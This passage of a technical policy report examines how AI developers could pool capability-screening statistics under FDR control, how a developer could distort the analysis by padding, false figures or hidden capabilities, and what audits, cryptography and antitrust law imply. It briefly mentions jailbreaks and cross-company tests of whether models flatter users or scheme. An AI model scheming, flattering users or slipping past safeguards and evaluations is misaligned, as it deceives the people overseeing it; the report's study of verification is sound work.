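These methods protect the underlying records but release the list of flags, which is often what AI developers need to keep secret. They also suit large samples better than small tests. In Wang and colleagues' procedure, the standard deviation of the noise is √(2k) × s/μ, where k is the number of p-values selected, s is how far one record can move a test statistic, and μ sets the privacy level. On a test of 20 tasks with a threshold of 20%, one task moves the test statistic by about 0.56 standard errors. If one record could move every test by this much, selecting 30 p-values at μ = 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 4.3 standard errors, which is larger than the shift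 of three standard errors that real capabilities produce in the three-developer example.

### Padding a test battery

A developer can distort the joint analysis without sending a false number. Suppose B adds 300 tests that its model is sure to exceed. B now reports 400 tests and a null share of 0.175, both correct. The totals are 640 tests and 270 true null hypotheses, so the pooled null share is 0.422 and

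β = (10 − 0.422)/(1 − 0.422) = 16.6,

down from 44.7. A's local level rises from 0.19 to 0.39, although nothing about A's model has changed.

If the signals are so strong that every real capability is detected, the p-value cut-off is 1/β, which rises from 0.022 to 0.060. A has 180 true null hypotheses, so its expected false flags rise from about 4 to 11, and its own FDR rises from 17% to 35%. A's list is now much less reliable, yet the joint FDR falls from 7.9% to 4.2% because B's 300 easy flags are all correct.

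Simply Statistics (2015), a statistics blog, gave a more extreme example using q-values. A test's q-value is roughly the lowest estimated FDR at which the procedure would flag it. A p-value of 0.8 had a q-value above 0.99 when the other null hypotheses were true, but only 0.0001 alongside many real effects.

Other methods that pool flags have the same weakness. In the e-BH example with 54 tasks per test, B's padding would lower the required e-value from about 77 to below 19. Pournaderi's guarantee for budgeted BONuS-GA holds even if an adversary chooses the size of each battery and which null hypotheses are true, but it covers only the joint list. If A ran BH separately at a fixed level, B's padding would not affect A's flags.

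The problem is more general than padding. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, point out that choosing a subset of the flags can raise the FDR above its target. Their alternative lets the user pick any set of tests, even after seeing the results, and gives an upper limit on the number of false flags in that set.

The procedure tests combinations of null hypotheses. It rejects a combination only if a test at level α rejects that combination and every larger one containing it. The limit for a chosen set is the size of the largest combination within it that the procedure does not reject. With probability at least 1 − α, the limits are correct for all possible sets at once.

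Applying the Simes test at α = 0.1 to each combination of the ten p-values in the first section gives an upper limit of three false flags among the six BH flags. For the two weakest flags, the limit is two, so both could be false. A could apply this procedure to its own battery without anyone else's data. Even in a joint analysis, B's padding could not lower the limit for A's flags, because extra tests only add combinations that the procedure must reject.

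### False numbers

B can also lie. The table shows how B's report affects A, which follows the method honestly and estimates its null share correctly. Each real capability shifts its test statistic by three standard errors, so the figures for padding are slightly lower than those above.

| What B reports | β | A's local level | A's true flags (of 20) | A's false flags | A's own FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
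| The truth: 100 tests, null share 0.7 | 44.7 | 0.19 | 16.4 | 3.3 | 17% |
| A padded battery: 400 tests, 0.175 | 16.6 | 0.39 | 18.4 | 10.0 | 35% |
| Too low a null share: 100 tests, 0 | 22.9 | 0.31 | 17.8 | 7.0 | 28% |
| Too high a null share: 100 tests, 1 | 77.5 | 0.12 | 14.9 | 1.7 | 10% |
| Invented tests: 2,000 tests, 1 | 505 | 0.02 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 2% |

Over-reporting the null share makes the other developers' analyses stricter. If B then computes its own local level from the false null share of 1, it flags all of its tests. If it uses the true share of 0.7, its level falls from 0.071 to 0.042 and it raises fewer flags. Over-reporting therefore suits a developer that wants fewer flags everywhere. In the last row, B's two made-up numbers reduce the real capabilities that A and C together find from 33 to about 18, out of 40.

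A sudden rise in the total to 2,240 tests would look suspicious, but a null share of 1 would not, because honest developers with models well below the thresholds would often report 1 too. Secure summation makes lies harder to trace, because nobody sees who sent which figure. Developers could add range proofs, which show cryptographically that a hidden number lies within agreed limits. These would rule out 2,000 invented tests but not a false null share within the limits.

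B can also send the correct numbers and then ignore the resulting local level. The coordinator can calculate that level if it has B's figures, but nobody can check whether B used it, because the p-values, the BH calculation and the flags all stay at B.

### Corrupted p-values

Engineers call participants that send corrupted data Byzantine. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Multiple Testing with False Discovery Rate Control*, studied what they can do to a joint analysis in which every site sends all its p-values to a coordinator, which runs BH. In the worst attack they consider, the attacker knows which of its null hypotheses are true. It changes those p-values to 0 and the p-values of real effects to 1. With independent tests, the joint FDR becomes

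a × E[1/max(R, 1)] + α × h/m,

where a is the number of true null hypotheses at the attacker's sites, h is the number at honest sites, m is the total number of tests, and R is the number of flags after the attack. If B did this in the three-developer example, there would be about 112 flags. The joint FDR would be roughly 70/112 + 0.1 × 200/340, or 68%. Nearly all of this comes from B's own false flags.

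A real attacker wouldn't know which null hypotheses are true, but it can run BH on its own p-values and treat the unflagged ones as null. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations with 10,000 tests, this did almost as much damage as knowing the true nulls. The coordinator can restore FDR control by replacing the attacker's zeros with random numbers between 0 and 1, but only if it knows which sites are corrupt and how they are cheating. Subtler attacks defeat this remedy, such as rescaling the p-values the attacker believes are null into the range of those it believes reflect real effects, and vice versa.

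An attacker can also shuffle its genuine p-values among its tests. This raised the FDR less, and the increase grew in proportion to the share of corrupted sites. Proportion-matching would not detect the shuffling because it leaves the test count and the estimated null share unchanged. B could therefore report both numbers accurately and still flag the wrong capabilities.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (Chen, Szechtman and Seri, 2025) shows that changing even one p-value can break FDR control when there are few flags. The attacker lowers a large p-value from a true null hypothesis enough for it to be flagged, which may also raise the cut-off and add other flags. If BH would otherwise raise one correct flag and the change adds only the one false flag, half of the flags are then false. With about 62 flags, as in the three-developer example, one such change adds at most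 about 1.6 percentage points to the FDR. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker sees every p-value and knows which null hypotheses are true, but they expect an attacker without this knowledge to do nearly as well when most null hypotheses are true.

Some corruption leaves the FDR unchanged. *False Discovery Rate Based Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantines* (Vempaty, Ray and Varshney, 2012) considers sensors that report 1 − p instead of p. If every null hypothesis is true, the altered values are still spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the FDR is still controlled.

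For AI developers, the more worrying case is a company that hides real capabilities, and an FDR guarantee offers no protection against this. If B changes the p-values of its 30 real capabilities to 1 before a joint BH analysis, its 25 or so true flags disappear, but the joint FDR stays at 7.9% because it depends only on α and the null share. A and C also lose about three true flags between them, because fewer flags make the common cut-off stricter.

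*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) studies testing when the party supplying the evidence has a stake in the result. Its main practical example is drug approval. If trials are expensive compared with the profit from approval, a company has little reason to test a drug it knows doesn't work. The company wants to reject the null hypothesis that the drug doesn't work, so a strict test protects the public. In capability screening, the null hypothesis is that the model lacks the capability. A developer that wants to avoid restrictions would prefer not to reject it, so a strict test works in the developer's favour. The incentives would resemble those in drug approval if the null hypothesis were that the model has the capability. The developer would then have to pay for evidence that the model lacks it, such as the 299 clean trials in the earlier example.

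### What audits and secure computing could verify

Secure multiparty computation could replace the two-number exchange. It lets several parties run a calculation on their private data so that each learns only its own output. The three developers could use it to run BH on all 340 p-values, with each receiving only its own flags. They would not need to estimate the null share, and they would be guaranteed the same cut-off. But the calculation would not detect misreported p-values.

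Cryptographic commitments would make it harder to change the inputs later. Before testing, each developer would publish a digital fingerprint of a file listing its tests, thresholds, numbers of trials and planned elicitation. If the developer adds enough random data to the file first, the fingerprint reveals nothing useful about its contents, but a file changed later would no longer match. After testing, each developer would do the same for its results. These commitments would stop B from adding 300 tests after seeing the scores, but B could still plan a padded battery from the start, so the developers would also have to agree on what counts as one test.

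B could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its flags follow from the committed p-values at the assigned level, without revealing the p-values. The proof would verify the arithmetic, but not that the p-values came from the model B intends to release.

To check that, an auditor needs access to the records and the model. Random checks would catch large-scale fraud fairly easily. If B had falsified 30 of its 100 results, checking eight at random would give a 95% chance of including at least one falsified result. If B had falsified only one, the chance would be 8%, and the auditor would need to check 95 results to reach 95%. Comparing logs with reported scores is more reliable than repeating a test, because scores vary by chance and repeating a small test will often fail to reproduce an honestly reported flag.

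B could avoid flags without falsifying anything by eliciting capabilities weakly, and an auditor could not detect this from the logs. The auditor would have to run its own elicitation, at least on the tests that matter most. An auditor with that much access could also collect all the p-values and run BH on the joint list, so the developers would not need proportion-matching.

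## Who could run it, and under what law

To pool their results, rival companies would need a coordinator they all trust and some confidence that the exchange is legal. They already have a channel for sharing safety information, and some of that information is much more dangerous than the p-values they would pool.

### What developers already share

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about risks. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards); threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's examples of these involve weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and model autonomy, the main subjects of developers' test batteries.

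The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use the information they receive for only nine purposes, one of which is to inform safety evaluations, including automated benchmarks. Exchanging test counts and null shares would seem to fit that purpose, although the brief does not mention pooling test statistics.

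The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had used the channel to develop evaluation datasets for prompts with both harmless and harmful uses. The Forum gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the exchange concerned capabilities. Still, an attacker can use a jailbreak immediately but can do almost nothing with a p-value that has no test name. The Forum's reporting tiers for biological evaluations also allow detailed analysis to circulate in trusted networks that may include other developers. Security is therefore not a strong reason to send only two numbers, though commercial secrecy may be.

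OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own internal tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some safeguards and published the results in August. Most of the tests measured behaviour, such as whether a model would cooperate with misuse, flatter users or scheme, rather than dangerous capabilities. The models were also already on the market, so this was not pre-release screening. But the same arrangement would work for capability tests. A tester that runs one battery on both companies' models, with the same grader and thresholds, has all the p-values and can apply the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure to them directly.

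Developers may come to cooperate more closely. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three had also discussed creating a standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Such a body could set common thresholds and define what counts as one test, both of which any pooled analysis needs.

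### Choosing a coordinator

Proportion-matching makes sense only if developers trust the coordinator with a test count and a null share but not with p-values. A coordinator that is allowed to hold the p-values can run ordinary BH on a single pooled list, which avoids the problems with estimating null shares.

The coordinator doesn't need every p-value. The BH cut-off can never exceed α, so at α = 0.1 the developers could withhold every p-value above 0.1. In the three-developer example, if each real capability shifts its test statistic by three standard errors, they would send their test counts and about 94 of their 340 p-values, without test names. The coordinator would send back one cut-off.

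| Possible coordinator | What it already sees | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and capability information that members volunteer | A working channel with legal rules | Only six members |
| Government institute, such as CAISI or UK AISI | Some unreleased models, and the results of its own tests | Access before release and no commercial stake | Companies may fear that their results will lead to regulation |
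| Independent evaluator, such as SecureBio | The results of its own tests on several companies' models | The same test for every company | It depends on companies for access and may cover only one domain |

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that the Forum's members do not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any smaller company. The Forum plans to try sharing with other developers, but for now a joint false discovery rate (FDR) calculated at the Forum would leave out part of the industry.

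Government institutes could reach more companies. Under a recent executive order, the US government asks American developers to voluntarily let it review new frontier models for 30 days before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could use such a period to run the same battery of tests on every company's model. It could then compute its own p-values without needing anyone else's, although 30 days may be too short to elicit the models' capabilities carefully.

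Asking companies for their internal results would be harder. The Forum's May brief warns that companies share less when they fear penalties, legal liability or losing a competitive advantage, and says that taking part in a sharing scheme should not trigger a duty to report. A null share shows roughly how many thresholds a model exceeds, which a regulator would want to know. Developers might therefore insist on sending a government coordinator as little as possible. Even then, sample-and-forward with secure summation would be the better choice for small batteries.

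An independent evaluator that ran the same tests on everyone's models would give the most comparable results. The Forum is probably the easiest place to start, since its members have already signed an agreement and built the channel. Either one could run ordinary BH, so the one-shot method would be unnecessary.

### What disclosure laws already require

Some authorities already receive summaries of developers' tests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Developers also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety. New York's RAISE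 Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar as amended and is due to take effect in January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. Most large American developers signed the accompanying code of practice in 2025, though Meta refused. Under the code, developers give the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models, including the model's evaluation results.

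None of these rules requires p-values, null shares or an error rate for the whole battery. A summary can satisfy California's law without giving the number of trials, which is needed to compute a p-value. But the AI Office probably already holds more information about several companies' tests than they would share under proportion-matching. If the office asked for trial counts and thresholds, it could run a joint analysis without competitors exchanging any information.

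The state rules may not last, because a draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Lehane listed the framework from the bill's two sponsors among the measures OpenAI favours.

### The antitrust question

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the benefits. Exchanging information can be illegal if it helps competitors raise prices or limit output, but it is not automatically illegal.

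Sharing information can be unlawful even when it goes through a third party. The American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* describes the case against Agri Stats, which collected data from meat producers. The US Justice Department alleged that the information Agri Stats sent back enabled producers to raise prices and reduce output, and the case ended in a settlement. A coordinator that collects numbers from AI companies and returns a number to each would work similarly, although the numbers would not be about prices.

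AI companies also have a more immediate reason for caution. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint relies heavily on public statements. Anthropic's chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown in an essay, and leaders of the other companies publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself for safety, but they object to companies doing it together. The complaint isn't about sharing test results, but it shows that public statements can be enough to attract a lawsuit.

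### The proposed exemption

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would give companies more protection. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would let companies exchange information about listed AI security risks and agree to delay or limit a model's development or release. The listed risks include help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, loss of human oversight, and AI that dangerously improves itself. The permitted purposes include evaluation and testing, so exchanging screening results would probably qualify.

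The protection has conditions. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. Recipients would need internal controls to limit other uses of the information. The information-sharing provision does not protect price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information.

Developers that only exchanged test statistics would not have to notify anyone. If they also agreed to hold back any model with a certain flag, they would first have to send the Justice Department a written description of the risk and the planned restriction. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) says the exemption would cover cooperation through the Frontier Model Forum, CAISI or the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, so the choice of coordinator remains open.

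The bill's prospects are unclear. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes an attempt to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. The Bloomberg story in Claims Journal cited a person who said the defence bill had absorbed the Schiff–Banks text, but it described the odds of Congress passing any AI proposal in 2026 as slim. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the law that served as a model, which has protected the sharing of cyber threat information since 2015, will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

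People disagree about whether companies need an exemption at all. The Just Security article, whose authors advised the bill's sponsors, argues that company lawyers now discourage researchers from contacting their counterparts at other companies. It cites testimony from the Forum's director that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. Lehane, however, said that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google.

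Others distrust the companies' motives. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had asked for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". These criticisms are about slowing development, which is a much bigger step than sharing test statistics.

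The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts in November whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would currently challenge a planned arrangement. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

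The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission currently have no general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew the previous ones in December 2024 and asked for comments on possible new ones in February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. In its comments, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

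Just Security objects that review letters often take months, and that agency guidance does not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. The delay would matter little here, because pooling is a fixed procedure that developers could submit for review once, before the first round. Private lawsuits are a more serious risk, as the subscribers' case shows.

### Do two numbers raise less concern than raw results?

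A test count and a null share contain no information about prices, customers or release dates. With secure summation, no company or coordinator sees another company's figures. The bill's requirement for internal controls would also be easy to meet, since the slope β is of little use to a product team.

But a change in a company's null share can reveal that it has a more capable model before that model is released, and secure summation offers only limited protection with so few companies.

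In 1993, the agencies set out conditions under which they would not normally challenge surveys of prices and wages in health care. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute to each statistic, none with a weight above 25%. The agencies have since withdrawn these conditions, which never covered AI tests, but they are a rough guide to how far a small group is from a clearly safe exchange. A, B and C would fail most of them, because there are only three companies, A has 59% of the tests, and screening before release needs fresh results. The Forum's six members could meet the conditions on the number of companies and their weights if their batteries were of similar size, but their results would still be too recent.

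Sending p-values to a trusted coordinator would reveal hardly any more to competitors than proportion-matching would. In proportion-matching, each developer can work out the pooled null share from β. In a pooled BH analysis, a developer that knew the cut-off of 0.0183 and the total of 340 tests could work out that there were about 0.0183 × 340/0.1 = 62 flags. Neither figure identifies a company or a test. The main difference is that the coordinator would know more if it received p-values, which matters less for competition if it is independent and keeps the information confidential.

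Agreeing on a common cut-off may be a bigger legal problem than sharing the results. A flag can lead a company to delay a model or restrict its use, so a plaintiff could describe the cut-off as an agreement to limit output. Developers could reduce this risk by letting each company decide how to respond to its own flags.

The companies would still need to justify the arrangement. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff can argue that they could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition. Separate BH analyses are an obvious alternative, since they require no exchange between companies and do slightly better in the three-developer example. The weak statistical case for proportion-matching therefore also makes the arrangement harder to defend legally.

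Appealing to public safety may not help much. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that courts are allowed to weigh safety against competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe work, and the Court rejected that defence.

On balance, sharing test statistics for screening seems much less risky than agreeing to slow development, but sending two numbers instead of p-values barely lowers the risk further.

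### What developers would gain

A developer that restricts a model because of a flag may lose customers to a competitor that has the same evidence but no flag because it uses a stricter cut-off. A common cut-off removes this difference, but it helps only if companies respond to flags in similar ways, and agreeing to do so is the kind of agreement most likely to cause antitrust problems.

Equal treatment doesn't require pooling either. Developers could all adopt a published rule to flag every p-value at or below 0.02, which would give an FDR of about 8.5% in the three-developer example. But if none of the three models had any of the capabilities, this rule would produce 340 × 0.02 = 6.8 false flags on average, and almost always at least one. A pooled BH analysis would raise one or more flags in at most 10% of such rounds. Pooling has the advantage of combining equal treatment with a limit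 on the joint error rate. An official could use that joint rate only if the developers also reported their flags, which stay with each company under the one-shot method.

No AI developer or evaluator appears to have tried proportion-matching on capability tests or published a proposal to do so. The Forum's members could try it on models they have already replaced. Those results would be months old and have little commercial value, so the members might agree to let the Forum see all the p-values and check how closely the one-shot method matched a pooled BH analysis.
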